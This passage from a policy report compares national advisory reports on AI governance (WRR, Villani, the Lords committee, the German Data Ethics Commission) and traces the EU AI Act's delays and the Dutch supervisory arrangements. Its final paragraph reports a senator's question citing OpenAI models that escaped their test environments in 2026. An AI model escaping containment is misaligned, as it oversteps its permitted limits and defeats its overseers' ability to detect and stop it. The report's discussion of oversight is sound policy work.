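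The committee's witnesses disagreed about liability. Two of them were law professors. Chris Reed expected the courts to find somebody responsible, as they always had, and Karen Yeung replied that by then somebody would already have been harmed. The committee could not tell whether existing law was good enough and referred the question to the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The Commission was already working on the law for self-driving cars, and that work led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The committee had asked for an answer as soon as possible, but the Commission did not publish its discussion paper on AI and the law in general until July 2025, seven years later.

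### Rathenau's two rights

In 2017 the Rathenau Instituut wrote *Human Rights in the Robot Age* for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which nearly all European countries belong. *Human Rights in the Robot Age* proposed two new rights. One is the right not to be measured, analysed or coached, where "coached" means having one's behaviour steered by technology. The other is the right to meaningful human contact, proposed mainly out of concern about care robots for elderly people.

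A right of this kind can outlast any particular technology, but it needs exceptions, because someone who claims a benefit can't reasonably refuse every check on their income. The first right would be more useful against hidden analysis that goes beyond the claim, such as SyRI's. The second might give an accused claimant a conversation with an official, a small thing that many people in the childcare benefits scandal would have welcomed.

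The Assembly took up both proposed rights in a non-binding recommendation in April 2017. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, contains neither.

### The WRR's registers, licences and feedback

The WRR's second recommendation was to improve public understanding of AI, starting with algorithm registers. Amsterdam already had one, with entries on parking enforcement, reports of public nuisance, illegal subletting and crowd monitoring. Each entry described what data the city had used to train the algorithm, what officials did with the output and how the city dealt with bias. The WRR warned that a register adds little unless people discuss its contents and officials respond when somebody finds a problem.

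"Mission AI" recommended, as its fourth point, a system of training and certification, possibly including an AI licence for people. The Dutch police had a program that sent officers to public parks to prevent car theft, because cars get stolen where people gather and people gather in parks. Anyone with common sense would ignore that advice, but other mistakes are harder to spot without training. The WRR compared AI to electricity, which everybody uses but only certain technicians need a certificate to work with. It would likewise certify only those who actively work with AI or are responsible for its use. It left open whether a licence should be compulsory.

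The fifth recommendation was to help civil society organisations. Trade unions, tenants' associations and patient groups know the people whom AI affects, but often know little about AI. The WRR suggested grants and training, and wanted the government to consult these groups early when making policy.

The sixth was to make feedback from officials and citizens mandatory wherever the government uses AI. The WRR noted that this can be difficult. An employer that uses a recruitment algorithm never finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed. The same problem affects fraud scores. If investigators check only people with high scores, they find fraud only among them, and the model seems to be right. The obvious remedy is to check some claimants at random as well, though the WRR did not go into that much detail.

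### Laws for a "digital living environment"

The WRR's seventh recommendation was a broad legislative agenda, modelled on a 234-page paper on "legislation for the information superhighway" that the Dutch justice ministry published in 1998. That paper studied how the internet affected Dutch law, set out goals and a view of the government's role, and proposed statutes and a plan for carrying them out. The WRR thought later digital strategies were mostly lists of actions. It wanted the government to plan the "digital living environment" as it had once planned land use, while also quickly settling narrower questions such as liability, archiving and automated decisions.

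Some of the legal questions AI raises need only a clarification of existing law. For example, in 1921 the Dutch supreme court had to decide whether someone could steal electricity, which is not a tangible object. Other questions need new rules, but the WRR doubted that one set would suit every use of AI, because an error that makes an official call someone who owes no fine is far less serious than one that makes a car crash.

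The eighth recommendation was to legislate on mass surveillance, the state's dependence on private suppliers and the power of the large technology companies. The WRR wanted the government to keep control of essential digital facilities, if necessary by building them itself, to use its purchasing power to protect civic values, and to speed up the reform of competition law. These measures would not directly help the benefits claimant, because they concern who owns the system the agency depends on and whether the agency could ever replace it.

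The WRR's case for acting early rests on what it called the "moment of closure", when one of several competing designs of a new technology becomes the norm, the others disappear, and people stop arguing about it. Around 1900, inventors were building both electric and petrol cars. Petrol won, and roads, companies and habits formed around it. VHS became the standard for home video although its competitors were technically better. The WRR thought the same had happened with the internet, where governments held back and a handful of American companies shaped social media. It warned that changing course will be almost impossible once AI reaches that point.

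"Almost impossible" overstates how hard change is after closure. The WRR's own chapter describes how governments broke up oil and electricity monopolies long after these had become dominant, and electric cars are now replacing petrol ones. Closure does make change slow and expensive, which is a good reason to act early. The bigger difficulty is predicting closure, which is easy to recognise only afterwards. In 2021 nobody could have told a minister how much time was left to act, and a year later ChatGPT changed what there was to regulate. The WRR also advised legislators to proceed step by step, because special rules for AI would often be premature. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but a minister who followed them would still not know when to stop waiting.

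### The benefits agency under each set of rules

None of the advisers wrote a procedure for a benefits agency. The table shows what their general proposals imply for one.

| Adviser | Before use | During use | After an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| German commission | Published risk assessment and probably official approval | Labelling, record-keeping and perhaps live supervision | Individual reasons, liability as for an employee's mistake, lawsuits by associations |
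| Villani | Discrimination impact assessment | Audits with invented claimants | Certified evidence for the courts, compensation through group actions |
| Lords | Adherence to the AI code, and a system that can explain its decisions | Supervision by existing regulators | Existing law, pending the Law Commission's review |
| Rathenau | A check against the two new rights | Protection from hidden profiling, access to a human official | A human rights claim |
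| WRR | Entry in the register, trained and perhaps licensed staff | Mandatory feedback from officials and claimants | Corrections through that feedback, but no new legal remedy |

The German scheme is the most complete, and Villani's is the best at finding discrimination. The WRR's proposals offer the most to the officials who use the system and the least to a claimant who has already lost money. This is odd, because the council was writing after the childcare benefits scandal and its report relays criticism that the EU's draft AI law gave citizens no right to complain.

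Rules for algorithms would not have prevented the worst of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which came from a harsh reading of benefits law. The Data Ethics Commission came closest to addressing the problem. It wanted a human to be able to override automated enforcement of the law, and any such enforcement to be proportionate to the offence. Feedback from parents might also have exposed the problem earlier if anyone had been willing to listen.

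### What became law

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half after the German opinion. Both schemes are EU regulations that apply across sectors. They set no special rules for the lowest-risk systems, impose stricter duties as the risk rises, and ban the systems with the highest risk. The Act has four classes: prohibited systems, high-risk systems, systems that need transparency, and all others.

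The Act differs greatly from the German commission's proposal, however. It lists high-risk uses, whereas the commission wanted a general method for assessing any system. The Act has no equivalent of level 4's live supervision, and developers assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses. The commission's proposal is better in scope, because the Act covers only AI and could therefore exclude a points formula that officials wrote by hand.

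The evidence that Germany's Data Ethics Commission influenced the Act is suggestive but thin. The European Commission described the five-level scheme in its February 2020 white paper on AI, and Paul Nemitz, an adviser in its justice department, was a member of the German body. But EU law on product safety already matched duties to risks, and the white paper favoured a simpler division between high-risk AI and everything else. The German body may have helped to make a graded scheme respectable without being the Act's source for it.

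Part of the Act has no German precedent. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the Parliament and the member states added a chapter on general-purpose models, which the law regulates by their capabilities. They also gave people a right to complain to a supervisor and, for many high-risk systems, a right to an explanation. These rights addressed part of the criticism that the WRR had reported.

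The EU AI Act's first bans have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as decisions on public benefits, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, as the European Parliament notes. In 2021 the WRR had pointed out how much the draft Act left to these bodies, though it worried that they were open to lobbying and knew little about fundamental rights. The delay has not satisfied critics who think the Act asks too much.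 Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels has only gained time.

The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only 5% of them in the register. The AI Act will require public authorities to record most high-risk systems in a European database, but this duty has also been postponed until December 2027. Authorities will also have to assign people with the right training to oversee these systems, a requirement similar to the WRR's proposed licence but without a certificate.

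Britain stayed close to the Lords committee's advice. In 2023 the government published five principles of its own, including safety, fairness and redress, and asked existing regulators to apply them without a new law. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in 2025, which loosened the restrictions on fully automated decisions while keeping the right to challenge them and request human intervention.

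## The public bodies and investment each report proposes

The WRR's final recommendation was that the government set up an AI co-ordination centre, as the first of the organisations needed to carry out its other proposals. It expected such organisations to develop around AI because states have always ended up building them around system technologies. Private companies started the railways in Britain and America, but governments came to regulate them and, in many European countries, to run them. In the Netherlands, the car led to a vehicle authority, an office for driving tests and an inspectorate for taxis and buses.

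### A centre without powers

Many ministries, inspectorates and agencies were running into AI without knowing much about it. Some of them worked together, but nobody organised this. The centre would have four functions:

- Platform: it brings together the government bodies that make, carry out and evaluate policy, and acts as a contact point for the EU.
- Knowledge: it keeps track of AI projects inside and outside government, perhaps in an annual monitor that parliament would review.
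- Facilitation: it helps with the WRR's other recommendations, such as the AI licence for officials.
- Positioning: it is independent but falls under one or more ministries, and a council of outside experts could advise it.

The centre would not make policy, at least at first. The WRR therefore wanted a ministerial subcommittee, a group of ministers who prepare cabinet decisions, to discuss AI and other digital matters. This link to ministers matters more than any of the centre's four functions, because without it nobody would have to listen to the centre.

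### The case for a single regulator

The WRR considered two stronger options, a ministry for AI and a single "algorithm authority", and thought it too early for either. Both might duplicate the work of existing bodies and would take a lot of time and money to set up. An authority that decides which algorithms are permissible would also need thorough knowledge of fields as different as healthcare, transport and defence, which the WRR called nearly impossible. At the time, only the United Arab Emirates had a ministry for AI.

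A central regulator need not rule on every use of AI, though the argument about knowledge counts against one that does. The Dutch Data Protection Authority applies one privacy law to hospitals, banks and shops without knowing how to run them. A central regulator could likewise examine the software and let the health inspectorate decide whether a hospital may use it. Few people can examine a complicated model, and if ten regulators compete for them, each will end up with one or two. With a central regulator, people who suspect that an algorithm has treated them unfairly would also know where to complain.

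General-purpose models have strengthened the case for a central body. A bank, a school and a ministry may all use the same model, and no sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself. The EU accepted this when it put the European Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising such models. The WRR's objections about overlap and cost still stand, but they are reasons to keep a central regulator small.

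### Co-ordinators, councils and a competence centre

Villani's proposal was the closest to the WRR's. He wanted a co-ordinator to work across ministries, with about thirty specialists whom any part of the state could ask for advice or help with experiments. He also wanted an ethics committee for digital technology and AI, open to public debate, much like the committee that has advised France on bioethics since 1983.

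France appointed its first co-ordinator in 2018, though with a much smaller team than Villani wanted. A pilot committee on digital ethics started work in 2019, and the government made it permanent in 2024. In 2025 France added a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, which is a network of existing organisations.

The Lords committee relied on existing regulators and three bodies that the British government was already setting up, rather than asking for a new regulator. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would advise on ethics and gaps in the rules, the Office for AI would carry out the government's strategy, and the AI Council would bring in experts from companies and universities. The committee worried mainly that these bodies would get in each other's way, so it wanted the government to define their roles clearly.

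Three years later, the WRR described the Office for AI as an example the Netherlands could learn from, and praised its guidelines for public bodies that buy AI. None of the three British bodies still exists under its original name. The AI Council ended in 2023. In February 2024 the science ministry absorbed the Office for AI, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. None of the three had a basis in law, so ministers could close or rename them as they liked. They could have done the same to the Dutch co-ordination centre unless parliament passed a law to protect it.

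The Lords committee did not foresee Britain's most important AI body. In 2023 the government created a taskforce for the most capable models, with an initial £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests leading companies' models for dangerous abilities, but it began without legal power to demand access to them.

Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed a national centre of competence for algorithmic systems, which would give technical help to existing supervisors while they kept responsibility for their own fields. This answers the WRR's main objection well, because the experts would work in one place and people who know the sector would still make the decisions. Germany did not build the centre at the time, but the labour ministry founded an AI observatory in 2020, and the consumer protection ministry later paid for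 a Centre for Trustworthy AI, run by a think tank. The idea returned in Germany's 2025 draft law to implement the EU AI Act, which gave the Federal Network Agency, the telecoms and energy regulator, a co-ordination and competence centre to support the other authorities.

The Rathenau Instituut wanted ministries to co-ordinate their policies on the social and ethical effects of digital technology, and it wanted a broad public dialogue about them. The WRR's centre would not provide such a dialogue, since it would bring together only officials and sometimes experts. The WRR includes citizens only in its other recommendations. The closest the Netherlands has come to such a dialogue is probably the "AI Parade", a travelling programme of debates, workshops and exhibitions by the national library and the Dutch AI Coalition, a partnership of companies, universities, civil society groups and government.

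### Villani's four sectors

Villani wanted France to concentrate on health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. The state is a major customer or regulator in all four, so it could influence them. He also proposed a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes, a supercomputer for researchers, and higher pay to keep them from leaving for American companies. He aimed to triple the number of people trained in AI within three years.

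The day after Villani presented the report, President Macron announced €1.5 billion for AI, to be spent by the end of 2022. Four institutes opened in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse in 2019, and the government expanded the network to nine "clusters" in 2024. The supercomputer, Jean Zay, also dates from 2019. In 2022 an international group of researchers used it to train BLOOM, an open language model about the size of GPT-3. Macron also promised to double the number of AI students, which is less than Villani wanted.

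Olivier Ezratty, a French technology consultant and writer, thought industrial policy was the weak part of the plan. He believed the plan did a good deal for research but included too little on how French companies would turn that research into products they could sell worldwide.

The history of Mistral, France's best-known AI company, partly supports him. Its three founders started it in 2023 after working for Google DeepMind and for Meta, whose Paris laboratory opened three years before Villani's report. So France got a company that builds large models, but its founders learned to build them at American firms. Villani's defenders can reply that these firms came to Paris for its mathematicians and computer scientists, whom French public money had educated. Both arguments seem partly right, and it is hard to say what would have happened without the plan.

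The other advisers said less about money. The Lords committee wanted a growth fund for small companies and more doctoral places. Ten days after the committee's report, the British government announced an AI deal worth up to £950 million, including contributions from companies and universities. The deal must have been in preparation for months. The German commission did not need to write a spending plan, since the federal government published its own AI strategy in November 2018. The strategy promised a hundred new professorships and €3 billion by 2025, which the government raised to €5 billion in 2020.

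### An identity and a diplomacy

The WRR did not name an amount either. Its third recommendation was that the Netherlands choose an "AI identity" by specialising in one kind of AI or taking on a particular international role. The government would then find out what data, networks and other technology the chosen fields needed, and could support them by buying AI strategically. This resembles Villani's choice of sectors, except that the WRR left the choice to the cabinet.

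The WRR's ninth recommendation was "AI diplomacy", which means looking for partners, mainly within the EU, instead of trying to win a race. The WRR pointed to CERN, the laboratory near Geneva where European countries pool their money for particle physics, as the model for research. For products, it pointed to the aircraft maker Airbus and to Galileo, the European alternative to GPS. It also wanted the Netherlands to protect important companies from takeovers and to take technical standards more seriously, since China was trying to get its own standards accepted internationally.

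This is sensible advice for a country of about 18 million people, but the examples make European co-operation look a little more successful than it has been. The WRR also cited Gaia-X, a Franco-German project for a European data and cloud service. In the month the Dutch report appeared, the French cloud company Scaleway left Gaia-X in protest at the influence of its large non-European members, and the project never produced a serious rival to the American clouds. European co-operation has worked better where the EU pays. In 2025 the EU agreed to contribute €70 million to an AI supercomputer and expertise centre in Groningen, alongside €130 million from the Dutch government and the region.

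### The cabinet declines to choose

The Dutch cabinet replied to the report point by point in *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI’* in October 2022, eleven months after the report came out. It agreed with most of the recommendations and usually responded by listing what the government was already doing. For example, it agreed about diplomacy and mentioned a seminar in Silicon Valley during a visit by Queen Máxima. On the licence for people who work with AI, it pointed to the training requirements in the coming EU AI Act.

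The cabinet refused to pick domains, arguing that AI has such broad effects that it is better to invest in knowledge many sectors can use. The WRR's own argument that AI will end up everywhere supports the cabinet here, because it is odd to specialise in a technology that everyone will use. The WRR could answer that a small country can't be good at everything, however widely a technology spreads. The cabinet still named energy, health, transport and logistics, and the technical industry as sectors where work was already going on. It also declared human-centred AI, meaning AI that is transparent, explainable and free of discrimination, a core value of the Dutch "AI identity". This is not very distinctive, since the whole EU says it wants the same.

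The Dutch cabinet said it saw value in more co-ordination but did not offer the co-ordination centre the WRR had proposed. The table compares what the WRR asked for with what it got.

| The WRR's proposal | The cabinet's answer |
|---|---|
| A platform for ministries, supervisors and agencies | A committee of senior officials on digitalisation, and a regular meeting on AI between all ministries |
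| An annual monitor of AI for parliament to review | Officials keep track of relevant research and policy |
| Independent status and a council of experts | No equivalent, but contact with outside parties such as the Dutch AI Coalition |
| A ministerial subcommittee on digital matters | The officials' committee advises the existing subcommittees |

The Dutch cabinet kept most of the platform function but dropped most of what would have made the centre visible to outsiders. In its covering letter, the *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022), it went further than the WRR in one respect by announcing an algorithm supervisor for 2023.

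### The debate of January 2023

A parliamentary committee discussed the reply on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. The lower house's record of the meeting, *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (Tweede Kamer, 2023), lists four members of parliament as present. One of them, Queeny Rajkowski of the liberal VVD, had that day co-signed a newspaper article written entirely by ChatGPT.

Danai van Weerdenburg, of Geert Wilders's right-wing PVV, called the cabinet's reply "windowdressing" and an insult to the WRR. She said six members of the government had taken a year to produce eighteen pages about what they were already doing. Her example was the €2 million a year the cabinet had set aside to help people think critically about AI, which she recognised as the budget for teaching people to use a computer. The state secretary for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, replied that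 basic skills were part of the answer but that demystifying AI would take much more.

Van Weerdenburg wanted an independent centre where anyone could go with questions. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, of the social-liberal D66, also asked for a centre of expertise. Micky Adriaansens, the economics minister, thought a centre was unnecessary because the officials' committee, the roughly 500-member AI Coalition and a new directorate at the Data Protection Authority already provided the co-ordination. She added that putting the work outside the ministries would move the responsibility elsewhere.

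Both sides described the centre somewhat differently from the report. The WRR had meant it mainly for officials rather than the public, and had placed it under one or more ministries, so the minister's worry about responsibility hardly applied. Her better argument was that co-ordination is a goal and a centre is only one way of reaching it. But parliament would then need a way to check whether the goal had been reached, which the annual monitor would have provided. Adriaansens promised progress reports from the ministries themselves, which Van Weerdenburg distrusted.

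In March 2023, the motion *Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga* proposed setting up the WRR's centre after all, but the government kept to its own arrangement.

Adriaansens also defended the government's spending, saying that the €230 million it was putting into AI knowledge, innovation and talent was really a lot of money. That is about €13 per inhabitant, compared with €22 in Macron's plan and €60 in the German one, although the three budgets cover different years and probably count different things. Two days before the debate, Microsoft had announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion. Given investments of that size, the differences between the European plans matter less than the WRR's point that these countries would do better to work together.

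### Who supervises AI in the Netherlands now

The algorithm supervisor became a directorate within the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP). It started in January 2023 with €1 million for that year and €3.6 million for 2024. Its task was to co-ordinate other regulators' work on algorithms, so the part of the government that most resembles the WRR's centre was placed within a regulator instead of a ministry.

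The EU AI Act has since required the Netherlands to decide which authorities enforce which rules. A government letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur* (2026), sets out a plan for ten authorities to supervise the Act. The financial regulators AFM and DNB would cover banks and insurers, the labour inspectorate would cover lifts, and two senior figures from the highest courts would cover AI in the administration of justice. The AP would enforce the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for most high-risk uses, including education, recruitment, policing and public benefits. According to Conventus Law, the AP would also co-ordinate the system with the RDI, the inspectorate for digital infrastructure. The RDI would be the central contact point.

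This is roughly halfway between the two models. The sector regulators still oversee the products and markets they know, as the WRR preferred, but one authority has to judge software for schools, employers, the police and benefits agencies, which is a wider range of fields than the WRR had thought any single body was likely to know.

The law that would give these authorities their powers was still a draft in June 2026. The AFM found it workable in principle but asked for changes to the division of tasks and for attention to staffing and data sharing, according to Drimble's *Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening uitvoerbaar, maar aanpassingen nodig voor effectief toezicht* (2026). The more obvious problem is that the AP's budget for all its work will fall by €3.1 million in 2027, to €56.8 million, according to Monterie's *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (2026). The high-risk rules begin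 to apply in December of that year.

None of these arrangements clearly covers an AI system that acts on its own in ways nobody intended. In September 2026 a senator for the Party for the Animals, Nicolaï (2026), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, asked five members of the government which Dutch and European bodies may detect, investigate and if necessary immediately stop such a system. He cited OpenAI's models, which had escaped from their test environments that year. He also asked whether the Dutch intelligence services and the national counter-terrorism co-ordinator still judged the chance of autonomous AI affecting national security to be very small, as they had in December 2024.
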